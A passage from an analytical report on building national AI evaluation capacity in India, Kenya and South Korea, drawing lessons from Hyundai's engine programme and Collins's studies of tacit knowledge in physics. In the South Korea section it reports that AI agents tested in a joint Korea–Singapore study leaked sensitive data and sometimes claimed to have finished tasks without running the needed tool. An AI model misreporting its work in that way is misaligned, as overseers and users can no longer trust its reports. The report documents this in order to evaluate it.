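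Official accounts differ on whether the institute exists yet. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, described it in March as already at work. A July government release also treated it as set up, according to a summary on an exam-preparation site, Ease My Prep's *Safe & Trusted AI Pillar under IndiaAI Mission Strengthens Citizen Trust* (2026). But on 1 October the Hindustan Times ran an opinion piece titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026). Six days later Sudeep Shrivastava, the mission's chief operating officer, said the mission would add more projects once the institute was formally constituted, according to Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). His account is probably the most reliable, since he helps run the programme. If he is right, the institute was still a set of research grants twenty months after it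 was announced. AISI's predecessor had begun testing unreleased models within about eight months.

The mission has, however, approved grants for 13 projects. An answer to the upper house of parliament, Rajya Sabha (2024), lists explainable AI, governance testing and tools for auditing algorithms among the subjects of the first round. The Press Information Bureau (2025) reports that a second call, opened in December 2024, drew more than 400 proposals, and that a committee had chosen five of them by October 2025. Even if most of the proposals were weak, many more people in India seem to want to do this work than the programme pays for.

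Ease My Prep's list of the main projects includes detecting fake video and cloned voices, reducing bias in medical AI, and "machine unlearning", which removes the influence of selected data from a trained model. These are sensible subjects for India, but they mostly concern building safer systems or catching fakes. None of the listed projects evaluates the American and Chinese models that Indians use.

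Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, which has two of these projects, told the October conference that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". This is too sweeping, since Dias describes how Indian evaluators adapted BBQ, a set of questions that exposes stereotypes in a model's answers. The original covers race, religion, gender and several other traits, but not caste. The evaluators went through the questions by hand, dropping, changing or adding some, and had other people confirm that they made sense in India. They then translated the questions into seven Indian languages, had translators check the results and devised new ways of scoring, all before they could test a model. Vatsa's claim is more defensible if he means that developers don't use Indian tests, because a test that developers ignore gives India little influence over the models it imports.

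### Budget, computing and access

The IndiaAI Mission began in 2024 with a five-year budget of about ₹10,372 crore, or $1.25 billion at the time (a crore is ten million). The original plan set aside ₹20.46 crore for safety, about $2.5 million, or 0.2 per cent of the total. All the spokes together would share roughly $500,000 a year, while AISI receives the equivalent of almost $90 million a year. The safety share may have grown since, but a separate budget and headcount for the institute are hard to find.

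The mission has had less to spend than its headline total. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) reports that the mission spent ₹19 crore in its first year. The government then budgeted ₹2,000 crore for the second year, cut that to ₹800 crore, and budgeted ₹1,000 crore for the third. If the mission spends all of the ₹800 crore and the ₹1,000 crore, it will have used less than 18 per cent of the headline total in three of its five years.

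India has enough computing power to test the leading open-weight models if it had a team to do so. The mission has granted 9.3 million hours on graphics processors to various projects. Thirty large processors, enough to hold and run Kimi K3, would use about 22,000 hours in a month of continuous work, less than a quarter of one per cent of that amount. Neither India nor Kenya appears to have an agreement like AISI's to test closed models before release or with their safeguards off.

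### Kenya's seat in the network

Kenya joined the network in San Francisco in November 2024. Philip Thigo, the president's special envoy on technology, represented the country, according to Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. Kenya is still the only African member, as it was at the launch, according to state broadcaster KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*.

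The best evidence of Kenyan testing comes from the network's joint exercises, where Kenya mostly translated prompts into Kiswahili and judged the answers. This work requires skill, but it doesn't show whether a Kenyan team could design its own test. As with India, a budget and staff list would reveal more than network membership does, but neither is easy to find.

Foreign grants and multinational companies pay for most AI research in Kenya, according to the International Science Council (2026). A Kenyan university that wants to test a company's model may end up asking that company for funding, though such funding need not bias any particular study. Kenya also has no dedicated AI law and relies on its Data Protection Act of 2019, which was not written with model testing in mind. In September 2026 the country was still working towards an AI policy. *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report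 shows growing capabilities* (Kimaiyo, 2026) describes officials and academics meeting at Daystar University to hear the findings of an international safety report.

Kenya has been much more active in diplomacy. Orwongo (2026), in *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules*, credits it with helping to establish two UN bodies on AI and leading the UN Environment Assembly to a resolution on AI governance. In July 2026 a Kenyan university, JKUAT, became a founding member of a UN-supported network for building AI skills. A few capable diplomats can achieve a lot in such forums. Their contacts may also help Kenyan engineers find training abroad, though the government would still have to employ those engineers when they came home.

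### What the readiness assessment measures

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed how ready 24 countries, including India but not Kenya, were to govern frontier AI. For each country, researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions from public documents such as laws, official websites and published test reports. They grouped the questions into 22 indicators and gave each indicator a tier from S, the highest, down to D. They considered laws and institutions as of 31 August 2026 and actions since January 2024. They describe a country in tier S or A as having "relatively stable arrangements".

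Fewer than 40 per cent of the countries reached that level for red-teaming, system testing and safety audits, which means nine at most. About two-thirds did so for setting standards. The red-teaming tiers have the following conditions:

| Tier | Public evidence that a country needs |
|---|---|
| S | Red-team results for a specific model or system, results from testing a whole system or agent, and a procedure for assessing AI before deployment |
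| A | Both kinds of results; or system or agent results, a pre-deployment procedure and official guidance on testing |
| B | Red-team results alone; or a pre-deployment procedure plus either system or agent results or official guidance |
| C | A pre-deployment procedure, system or agent results, or official guidance |
| D | None of these |

Two published studies from any institution in the country, one on red-teaming and one on an AI agent, are therefore enough for tier A. Nobody checks whether the studies were good or whether the testers still work there. A careless test counts as much as a careful one, and the work of a skilled government team is not counted if its results are secret. The ratings are a useful record of what countries have published, but they don't measure skill. By contrast, the World Health Organization sends assessors to see how a drug regulator works before it confirms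 the regulator's maturity level.

Qiao and colleagues tried not to reward empty promises. They don't accept a new rule as proof that anyone has applied it. A country that has founded a safety institute but done nothing else gets only tier C for coordination and regulation. The researchers publish no overall scores or ranking.

High-income countries did best. Upper-middle-income countries and the combined lower-middle- and low-income group had similar overall results, both well below those of high-income countries, but the combined group was notably weaker in technical evaluation. That group contains only Egypt, Ethiopia and India. Each country was rated on four technical indicators, so changing one of the group's twelve ratings moves its technical result by about eight percentage points. Qiao and colleagues warn against extending their findings to other countries, and this group's results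 are not a sound basis for guessing how Kenya would have done.

The World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led organisation, published the assessment in November 2026. Two of its three leaders work at Chinese institutions, and the third, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is at Cambridge. The writing group came from Chinese institutions and the conference. Contributors included foreign bodies such as SaferAI and Smart Africa, and also Huawei and Alibaba Cloud, which have products to sell to the countries in the sample. China was one of those 24 countries. The criteria are published, though, so a sceptical reader can check a rating against the documents.

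### Copying the form of an institute

A government can create an organisation that looks right from outside but can't do its job. *Building State Capability* (2017), by Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock, calls this "isomorphic mimicry". The idea comes partly from biology, where a harmless snake may escape attack because it looks like a venomous one. Donors and foreign governments can see a new law or agency more easily than they can see whether it works, so they tend to reward it for looking right. Officials may sincerely believe that the agency will start working once it has the right structure, and the praise and money it attracts remove the pressure to find out whether it does.

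A safety institute could quite easily sign agreements, host conferences and publish principles without its own staff ever running a test from start to finish. One sign would be that nobody there could produce the records of a recent test or explain why another institute got a different score; another would be that its reports never embarrassed a supplier or a ministry. The strongest sign would be that, after several years, no official could name a purchase, a rule or a network defence that had changed because of the institute's findings.

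A new institute would fail most of these checks too, so repeating them each year makes them more informative. Neither country's work looks like pure mimicry, since India's grants fund research on India's own problems and Kenya's Kiswahili work contributed to a published test. But official Indian publications described the institute as working before the government had formally constituted it, which is a warning sign. A minister who believed them might think India could already check a model for itself.

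Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock recommend starting with a specific local problem, trying small solutions and expanding what works. They also warn that a new organisation can collapse if it has to take on a full workload too early. That warning is a good argument against giving a dozen new testers the duties of AISI.

### Barriers and proposals

Dias groups the barriers into diversity, lack of capacity, and legal and political hurdles, drawing on documents, consultations and interviews with 20 practitioners in East and Southeast Asia, Latin America and Africa. India has more than 120 languages, 22 of them official, so a test in seven languages still omits most of them. Adapting a test takes months. Few developing countries have the advanced processors that testing can require, and paid access to closed models can cost thousands of dollars. Weak regulation gives companies little reason to pay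 for testing, and some governments fear diplomatic trouble if they press foreign suppliers.

An expense of several thousand dollars can end a project at a Kenyan university but is tiny for a finance ministry, so a government can remove that barrier with a small, regular fund for computing and model access. It will find it much harder to supply experienced people. Dias suggests that countries first decide which risks matter most to them, then choose suitable tests and share resources with their neighbours. She also considers checks on how an organisation manages AI an easy place to begin because they require less computing, though they reveal little about what a model can do.

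*The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that developing countries differ too much to act as one bloc. It places India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in a group that seeks its own technology and rules, and most African Union members in a group that puts development first. It gives less weight to "seats at the table" than to whether countries can evaluate models, regulate what they buy, build datasets and get computing power. Kenya's record in the network and at the UN shows why the distinction between seats and abilities matters.

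They propose a regular international summit on AI capability, a shared fund for building skills, and rules that are phased in gradually in countries with few officials to enforce them. They also want regions to accept each other's testing tools. This would save work, but someone in each region would have to know enough to reject a bad tool.

Their most practical proposal is to put clauses against lock-in into cooperation agreements with foreign partners. For an AI service, such a clause might let the government take its data and test records to another supplier, require notice before the model changes, and allow independent tests with published results. The right to test would be especially valuable because it would give a small institute access it could not otherwise demand. It would be a small burden on the supplier, and it could bind Chinese suppliers as well as American ones. India has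 enough users to insist on such terms, but Kenya might have to negotiate together with its neighbours. A contract can't override an export order like the one that cut off two of Anthropic's models in June, so the right to move to another supplier matters too.

### Starting with local tests

A small institute has good reason to begin with languages and uses that foreign evaluators neglect. In Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), Srinivas Padmanabhuni, a specialist in AI testing, argues that tests for India must cover regional accents, caste, religion and differences in wealth. A tester in London is unlikely to know which surnames signal caste, or which Kiswahili phrases a fraudster would use. An Indian or Kenyan team would find it easier to recruit people who do. A ministry about to put a chatbot into a clinic or benefits office can act on the results straight away.

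Such tests may also influence developers. OpenAI's 2024 report on GPT-4o included results in five African languages, including Swahili, from tests developed with outside researchers. On one set of science questions in Hausa, GPT-4o scored 71 per cent, up from 6 per cent for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The tests probably did not cause this gain, since the newer model was better at most things, but they revealed a neglected weakness. A government can put more pressure on developers by refusing to buy models that fail such tests.

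The obvious objection is that this leaves others to evaluate the gravest risks. An AI agent doesn't need to speak the local language to break into a bank in Mumbai or Nairobi. In October 2026 India's technology minister promised a consultation paper within a month, but it was still not out by 6 December. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reports the ministry's explanation and links the delay to worldwide concern about AI and encryption. A team that had spent two years testing chatbots for caste bias could not have told the ministry how serious that concern was.

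A small institute that tried to cover hacking and biological weapons at once would probably do it badly, and perhaps dangerously, given what happened in AISI's hacking tests in July. Local tests teach skills that carry over to other tests, such as reading records, checking an automated grader and noticing a suspicious score, but they don't teach how a network intrusion works.

Testing safeguards combines the two kinds of work. A model that refuses to help with a poison in English may help when asked in Telugu or Kiswahili, and local speakers are best placed to test this. They could send the model's answers to a specialist abroad, who would judge whether they were dangerous. A small team could then contribute to work on grave risks that larger institutes can't easily do without its help.

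For Kenya, that and a few people who can read other institutes' evaluations critically may be a realistic goal for the next several years. India has less excuse to stop there, because it has the processors, many engineers and hundreds of research groups that have already asked to take part. Doubling the original safety budget would have cost another 0.2 per cent of the mission's money.

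## South Korea: from licensed car engines to an AI safety institute

In 1968 Hyundai Motor was assembling cars in South Korea from kits that Ford supplied from Europe. About 23 years later it was selling cars with an engine of its own design. In *Crisis Construction and Organizational Learning*, Linsu Kim (1998) used Hyundai and Cohen and Levinthal's idea of absorptive capacity to explain how a latecomer can learn a technology that others control. South Korea is now a good place to test his explanation on AI, because its AI Safety Institute has spent two years trying to catch up with Britain's.

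### From Ford's kits to the Alpha engine

Hyundai's engineers summarised the early years in *The Design and Development of the Hyundai Alpha Engine* (1989). After the Ford kits, Hyundai built the Pony, a small saloon of the mid-1970s. Most of its parts were Korean, but Hyundai made the engine and gearbox under licence from Mitsubishi. A company that makes a part under licence works from somebody else's drawings. Its workers learn to make the part well, but they don't necessarily learn why the designer chose that shape or what would happen if they changed it.

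Hyundai learned more from the parts it had to work out for itself. According to Hyundai Motor Group's company history (2023), its engineers took a sample car apart and reverse engineered the suspension, steering, brakes and exhaust. The company also had foreign help. The Italian designer Giorgetto Giugiaro styled the Pony, and five British engineers, including body and chassis specialists, joined the project, according to the enthusiasts' website Unique Cars and Parts.

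The engine took much longer. Ten years after the Pony, Hyundai still depended on Mitsubishi for its engines and gearboxes. *Inside Hyundais world class RD complex*, a blog post by jayjean, describes the team that set out to change this in 1984. Few of its 100 or so members had ever developed an engine, and they learned by trial and error with guidance from freelance Japanese engineers. The engine's designer told the car magazine Torque that it took five years of "countless setbacks and failures" to reach the pre-production stage. He also said that Mitsubishi had obstructed the work many times and that some people inside Hyundai had opposed it. This account comes only from the side that succeeded, but Mitsubishi did have a motive, since a customer with its own engine no longer needs a licence.

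The Alpha engine reached customers around 1991, six or seven years after the programme began. A Hyundai employee later told Auto123, a Canadian car website, that it was "our liberation engine" and that Hyundai by then sold engine technology to Mitsubishi.

### Knowledge, effort and crises

Linsu Kim divides absorptive capacity into two elements, prior knowledge and intensity of effort. In Cohen and Levinthal's equation, a firm's own research represents both. Separating them helps explain why Hyundai could make Mitsubishi's engines for a decade without being able to design one. It was gaining knowledge of manufacturing but was not yet putting much effort into design. Effort without prior knowledge can also fail, because a team that works day and night but knows nothing about combustion will break one engine after another without finding out why.

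Hyundai expanded its prior knowledge partly by bringing in what Linsu Kim calls "migratory knowledge", which can move between companies in forms such as drawings, machines or people. Hyundai prepared for each new technology, acquired it from abroad, assimilated it and improved it. What it learned in one round became prior knowledge for the next.

His more unusual claim, about effort, is that Hyundai's managers deliberately created crises to make people learn faster. An outside crisis, such as a recession, can frighten a company without making clear what its engineers need to learn, while a crisis that managers construct can show exactly how far the company falls short. Hyundai's executives wanted "a powertrain company like Honda" when their engineers were still fitting Mitsubishi's engines. Once they had committed to that goal, copying Mitsubishi more neatly would not have been enough.

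### Weaknesses of the research

Much of the research on absorptive capacity, including Linsu Kim's work on Hyundai, studies firms. A firm's managers can hire people, set a target and apply what they learn to the next product, whereas in a government one agency may test a model while another buys it and a third writes the rules. Kim later widened his framework to include government policy, competition and culture (Kim 2000, in *The Dynamics of Technological Learning in Industrialisation*), but he was still explaining how countries industrialise, not how regulators learn.

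Ability is hard to observe, so researchers also often measure research spending instead, as Cohen and Levinthal did. Spending is a poor guide to a safety institute's ability, because the institute could double its budget and spend the increase on conferences. Singapore's testers corrected their score on a maths test by more than six points after reading records with colleagues, which cost very little.

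The third problem is that people write about winners. Around the turn of the century, foreign companies bought three of South Korea's five car brands, which left Hyundai as the only independent Korean carmaker. If managers at the other companies also set nearly impossible targets, the targets can't explain why Hyundai did better. Linsu Kim reports a similar pattern of learning in other Korean industries, but that doesn't help if those industries were successes too. A fair test would compare companies that set such targets with companies that didn't, and would include the ones that failed.

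The claim about prior knowledge holds up best against these objections, because psychologists have tested it directly, for example on students learning a second programming language. People probably also need to attempt a task themselves, since Hyundai's years of licensed production did not teach it to design engines. The claim about crises is much weaker because one company's success is little evidence for it, though a manager might reasonably act on it.

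### The AI Safety Institute

South Korea's institute opened on 27 November 2024 as an affiliate of ETRI, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large state laboratory. It started with eight people on loan from ETRI and planned to grow to about 30, according to Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*.

Few people at South Korea's AI safety institute test models. In September 2026 a member of the National Assembly obtained staffing figures from the science ministry and the institute, which ZDNet Korea reported (Kim Dong-won, 2026, *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국…韓 안전 평가 인력 6명뿐*). The evaluation section had seven people. One dealt with law and standards, and the other six had to cover hacking, biological risks and attempts to get past safeguards. Japan's institute had 31 people and planned to reach 60 by the end of the year, with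 an eventual goal of 200. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the Japanese figure may include people who don't test models.

The institute's 2026 budget was 8.9 billion won (roughly £5 million), about a fourteenth of what Britain's AISI receives. It had five GPU servers, two of them rented. If each server holds the usual eight cards, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, three servers could load Kimi K3. The six testers could then run one copy, with little capacity left for other work.

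The government is spending far more on building AI than on safety. In its plan for 2027, the science ministry assigned 6.149 trillion won to models, computing and data, and 27.4 billion won to safety and trust, according to Park Jong-jin (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*. The ratio was 224 to 1, compared with 36 to 1 in 2024. The safety budget also covers work on fake video and ethics, as well as model testing. Some gap is to be expected because building models costs more than testing them, but safety spending was due to rise by 36 per cent while spending on models, computing and data more than doubled.

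The AI Basic Act, South Korea's general law on AI, passed in December 2024 and took effect in January 2026. The OECD describes it as a merger of 19 bills that provides for the institute and supports the AI industry. But the institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, says it can't approve or stop a release. It gives evidence to companies and the government, which make those decisions. The Assembly member who obtained the staffing figures wants to amend the Act so that the institute controls its own budget and hiring, which he argues it can't do properly as part of ETRI.

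### Forty-two evaluations and three agreements

The institute published its first full evaluation in December 2025, for which it used its own tools to test Kanana Essence 1.5, a model from the South Korean company Kakao. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reports that Kanana scored better on several safety tests than Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3. Both came out in mid-2024, so the result is weak evidence of how Kanana compared with the best models of its own time.

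In May 2026 the institute announced that it had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models between January 2025 and April 2026. That average of one every eleven or twelve days suggests mostly automated tests with little time for elicitation. Outsiders can't check this because the institute listed only the models and the kinds of test. Lee Na-yeon (2026) reports in *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로* that some people had begun to question what the institute was doing, and that the industry suspected it of not wanting to show how far Korean models were behind.

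It released much more in June, in a joint report with Singapore's institute on whether AI agents leak sensitive data. The agents sometimes did their jobs well but handled the data badly, and some claimed to have finished a task without running the necessary tool. The report identifies the models only as A, B and C. Kim Myung-joo has since promised to publish as much as possible unless the company concerned refuses, which leaves companies considerable control over what the public learns.

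The government and the institute also signed agreements with the three leading American developers.

| Developer | Korean signatory and date | What the agreement covers |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Science ministry, April 2026 | Safety frameworks and testing methods |
| OpenAI | AI Safety Institute, 17 June 2026 | Methods for testing high-risk uses, and joint tests with Korean-language data |
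| Anthropic | Science ministry, 18 June 2026 | Red-teaming of agents, misuse in Korean, and information on cyber threats |

South Korea was the fourth country to reach such an agreement with OpenAI, after the United States, Britain and Japan (IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026)). But the published terms cover methods and information, and do not promise access to any model before its release. In August the science ministry confirmed that none of the 42 evaluations had taken place before launch. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch* (2026) adds that South Korea has no legal channel for the institute to receive an unreleased model.

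The ministry answered that South Korea leads in publishing results after launch, and that Britain had done so only in two joint projects with the United States. The claim about Britain is wrong, since Britain's AISI had published its own findings on Claude Mythos Preview in April.

Kim Myung-joo, the institute's director, was franker in November. In an interview with ZDNet Korea, *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (Kim Dong-won, 2026), he named access to models as the main problem still to solve. Companies don't give the institute access just because it wants to test something, and he thinks South Korea will need both diplomacy and new rules to change that. He has also asked the government for a test facility cut off from outside networks. After AISI's accident in July, it seems sensible to have one before attempting the same kind of work.

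### Do the conditions for engines hold for evaluation?

South Korea has plenty of prior knowledge, and few other importing states could find so much of it nearby. In August 2026 the government narrowed its project for a national AI model to three teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage (Lee Gyu-lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Each team has people who know how training data can contain the answers to a test, or how safety training can wear off. ETRI has been training a model of about 100 billion parameters with the company NC AI, and it helps write international standards for red-teaming.

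Most of that experience is outside the institute, however. Hyundai hired the people it needed to work on its cars, but the institute has six testers and does not control its own hiring. The model builders also have well-funded projects that give them reason to stay where they are. The institute's host, ETRI, trains models itself, which creates a conflict of interest. If ETRI's model did badly in a test, the testers would be reporting on colleagues of the people who control the testers' budget.

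Effort is the harder condition to meet, because a bad evaluation is harder to notice than a bad engine. Hyundai's engineers knew at once when an engine broke, and buyers and foreign regulators noticed faults the engineers had missed. Hyundai could sell the Pony in Canada, for example, but not in the United States, where it failed emissions standards. If a tester fails to bring out a model's hacking ability, however, the report looks reassuring, so the ministry is pleased and the developer has no reason to complain. The mistake may be discovered only after an attack, if at all.

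An institute can create some of this pressure for itself. It could promise to publish its own scores for the next large open-weight model before seeing Britain's, and then explain every difference. This would be what Linsu Kim called a constructed crisis, because it would set a deadline and show the gap. It would also be much cheaper than an engine programme. Kim Myung-joo's plan to have foreign authorities accept Korean results might have a similar effect. If those authorities check the work and are willing to reject it, they would be the closest thing an evaluator has to demanding foreign customers.

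South Korea faced an outside crisis in the summer of 2026. It signed its agreement with Anthropic six days after the American export order of 12 June. Park Chan-kyong (2026), in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*, reports that fears of losing foreign models sped up the government's plans to build its own model to defend critical infrastructure. As Linsu Kim might have predicted, the crisis led to a lot of effort, but it didn't lead that effort towards testing.

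### Must a state build models to judge them?

Kim Myung-joo would like South Korea to evaluate models for the United States and China if the two ever need a third country to do it. He calls this a hope for now, and told ZDNet Korea that the role would require both frontier AI technology and skill in evaluation (Kim Dong-won (2026), in *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다*). If he is right that evaluators need frontier AI technology, most states that import frontier models cannot expect to judge them independently.

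His view has some merit. A person who has trained a model knows which records to ask a developer for and which explanations sound wrong, and can more easily fine-tune a model to bring out a hidden ability. A state with its own developers can also practise on unfinished models and put questions to the people who made them. Such work might keep specialists in the country who would otherwise leave for California.

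But Kim Myung-joo also says that Britain leads the world in evaluation, and Britain's AISI has never built a frontier model. Several of its leaders had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so experience of building models may still be useful. AISI's success shows that a government can hire people with that experience without paying for a model first. Testers can get more of it by fine-tuning open-weight models, which are only months behind the best closed ones.

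A team also learns little about the most serious dangers from a second-rank model. It can't learn to measure a complete attack on a company's network if the model gets stuck near the beginning. Much of the knowledge needed for such a test comes from people who break into networks for a living, and they don't need to have trained a model.

Cost further weakens the case for building a model. South Korea plans to start a separate frontier programme in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won, more than 500 times the safety institute's 2026 budget (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). Learning to evaluate other people's models is not a good reason for a government to build its own, though it may have other good reasons, such as securing a supply that no foreign power can cut off.

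Building second-rank models therefore helps a country learn to judge first-rank ones, but it is not necessary. South Korea already funds its national model teams, and it could make early access for the institute a condition of that funding. It could also lend a few of the teams' engineers to the institute for a year at a time. The institute would then gain its first experience with unreleased models at home, without having to persuade OpenAI or the US government to provide access.

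## Laser and sapphire laboratories: skills that written instructions did not pass on

South Korea's safety institute would gain from borrowing engineers who have trained models because they know things that their published papers leave out. Harry Collins, a British sociologist of science, spent years studying this kind of knowledge. In two of his studies, he followed physicists who could not get someone else's experiment to work from a written account. His 1970s study of laser builders is better known, but his 1990s study is closer to AI evaluation because the physicists were trying to repeat a measurement.

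### Building the TEA laser

A TEA laser is a gas laser that runs at atmospheric pressure. At that pressure, an electric current tends to jump through the gas in a single arc, but it must spread evenly for the laser to work. Early in 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced that it had solved the problem by using very short pulses.

By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built a TEA laser or were trying to. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed people at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories that helped pass on the technique. The laser was small and fairly cheap, at £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. Newcomers had journal articles, drafts and internal reports to work from. Several people had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, but nobody Collins spoke to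 had succeeded. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it".

The laboratories that learned to build the laser did so through contact with one that already had it working. Collins traced twelve useful transfers of information between laboratories. Four involved someone moving temporarily to work at the other laboratory, and the rest relied on visits and telephone calls. Many visitors failed to get the laser working when they returned home, and had to visit again or telephone.

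In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, Collins gives an example of what visitors picked up. The circuit diagram correctly shows a capacitor, a heavy component that stores charge, connected to the laser's top electrode, but circuit diagrams don't show the length of wires. A builder who has only the diagram will naturally put the capacitor on the bench, which makes the connecting wire too long for the laser to work. Visitors to a working laboratory have seen the capacitor on a metal frame close to the electrode.

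Sometimes the experts did not know what mattered. One laboratory gave others equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A laboratory that took this seriously could not make the electrodes. But another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that a conversation between the British laboratories could have saved about six months and £2,000.

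The builders seldom had such conversations because they were competing. Some scientists admitted that they answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. In Cohen and Levinthal's terms, the builders faced a low θ, because their rivals withheld information, and a low γ, because they could not make full use of what they were told. The laser study does not separate the two very well. Collins also concedes that a new experimental technique suited his argument unusually well, and that someone could in principle reinvent the laser without help.

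Collins heard of two attempts to learn to build the laser from someone who had all the details but had never built one, and both failed. If the same is true of AI evaluation, trainees would learn little from an office that only coordinates policy, however well informed it was, so a government should send them to a team that runs tests.

### Measuring how long sapphire vibrates

Mistakes are harder to notice in measurement than in laser building, because a faulty measurement still gives a number, while a laser builder knows whether the laser works.

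In the 1990s physicists were looking for a material for the mirrors of new gravitational-wave detectors, which register tiny ripples in space. They wanted one that keeps vibrating for a long time after something sets it in motion. The standard measure of this is the quality factor, Q:

Q = πfτ

- f is the number of vibrations per second.
- τ (tau) is the time in seconds that the vibration takes to shrink to about 37 per cent of its original size.

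For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University led by Vladimir Braginsky had reported Q values of up to 400 million for sapphire. The crystals vibrated roughly 40,000 times a second, so a Q of 400 million means the vibration took about 53 minutes to fade that far. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Glasgow and Perth in Australia tried to get the same result. Until the summer of 1999, nobody outside Moscow had measured a Q above about 50 million, at which the vibration fades in just under seven minutes.

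Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, describes how the Glasgow group eventually did better. (A journal published the study in 2001.) To measure Q, a physicist hangs the crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, makes it vibrate with an electric field, switches the field off and uses a laser to watch the vibration fade. But the crystal also loses energy through the thread, the clamp that holds the thread, and whatever air is left in the chamber. These losses add up:

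1/Q (measured) = 1/Q (sapphire) + 1/Q (apparatus)

A poor set-up can therefore make sapphire look worse than it is, but hardly ever better. If a crystal's true Q was 400 million and a Western laboratory measured 50 million, the sapphire accounted for only an eighth of the lost energy and the apparatus for the rest. Western physicists could not be sure that their apparatus was at fault, because the Russians might have had special crystals or might have been wrong.

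In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and soon after, a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Chekhov worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high reading. Chekhov left a piece of Russian sapphire behind, and the Glasgow physicists spent three weeks trying twenty ways of hanging it but never got a reading above about 20 million. When they told him, he checked his notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had said.

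He came back in the summer of 1999 with another crystal, and after a further week's work the group measured a Q of over 100 million. They got a similar result with sapphire grown in America, so the high Q did not depend on using Russian crystals. By September a member of the group had reportedly repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

Some of what the Glasgow physicists had learned was practical detail. Chekhov used a very short length of fine Chinese silk thread where they had used steel piano wire. For trial runs he accepted a poorer vacuum, which halved their two and a half hours of pumping. The thread also needed a little grease. The Moscow group had mentioned pork fat in a book but could not convey how much to use. Chekhov sometimes ran the thread behind his ear or across the bridge of his nose, and the Glasgow physicists found that only some of them had the right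 kind of skin for this.

They thought the most important lesson was patience. They had been tempted to accept a Q if several runs in a morning gave the same value, whereas Chekhov would make tiny changes for days before he believed such a result. Repeated runs reduce random error, but they can't reveal a fault that affects every run. The same limit applies to optstop, the AISI tool that stops a test once the estimate is stable. Testers can use it to decide when they have run a set-up often enough, but not to check whether the set-up is sound.

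Collins attributes only some of the Western delay to missing tacit knowledge, and his evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. The Glasgow group had a year of practice between Chekhov's two visits, which may partly explain its improvement, and its result was still well below Moscow's best. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had repeated the Russian measurement independently, with tungsten wire. So groups could probably learn the technique without a visit, but visits made learning it quicker.

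The visits also built trust. The Glasgow physicists came to believe the Russian results within a few days of arriving in Moscow, before seeing a high reading themselves, because the Russians worked so carefully. That confidence kept them going through months of failure, and the results turned out to be right. A government tester who spends a week with an AI company's capable and friendly staff may come away just as confident in the company's model, with less justification. An exchange with another safety institute carries less of that risk.

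Collins recommends that scientists publish how hard a measurement was by giving the number of months and failed runs it took the first time, and the number of runs an experienced person still needs. AI institutes could do the same with almost no extra work. A report might give the hours that testers spent on prompts and tools, the number of set-ups they tried and the score from each. A beginner elsewhere who got a low score after one afternoon would then know whether to keep going.

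### Can a skill disappear?

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied Collins's idea to nuclear weapons in a 1995 article, reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996). They interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories and studied how different countries had developed the bomb. They argue that textbooks will preserve the physics, but that designers also rely on judgement, which they pass on at work. If every country stopped designing and making these weapons for long enough, perhaps two generations, that judgement might die out. Later designers would then have to reinvent the bomb, which could be about as hard as inventing it.

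Mackenzie and Spinardi's best-known evidence comes from the Soviet Union. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet agents a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. According to the pair's newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Soviet designers set out simply to copy it but still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. American designers told the two sociologists that their computer programs, some a million lines long, did not remove the need for human judgement. Only a few dozen people in the United States had the full range of experience.

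The Soviet case is weaker evidence than it looks. As Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, the Soviet Union had to build a plutonium industry in a country devastated by war, so the four years do not measure how long its designers took to learn their craft. The argument also has a gap. The historical evidence shows that the skill is hard to acquire, but no country has yet given up nuclear weapons for two generations and then tried to make them again.

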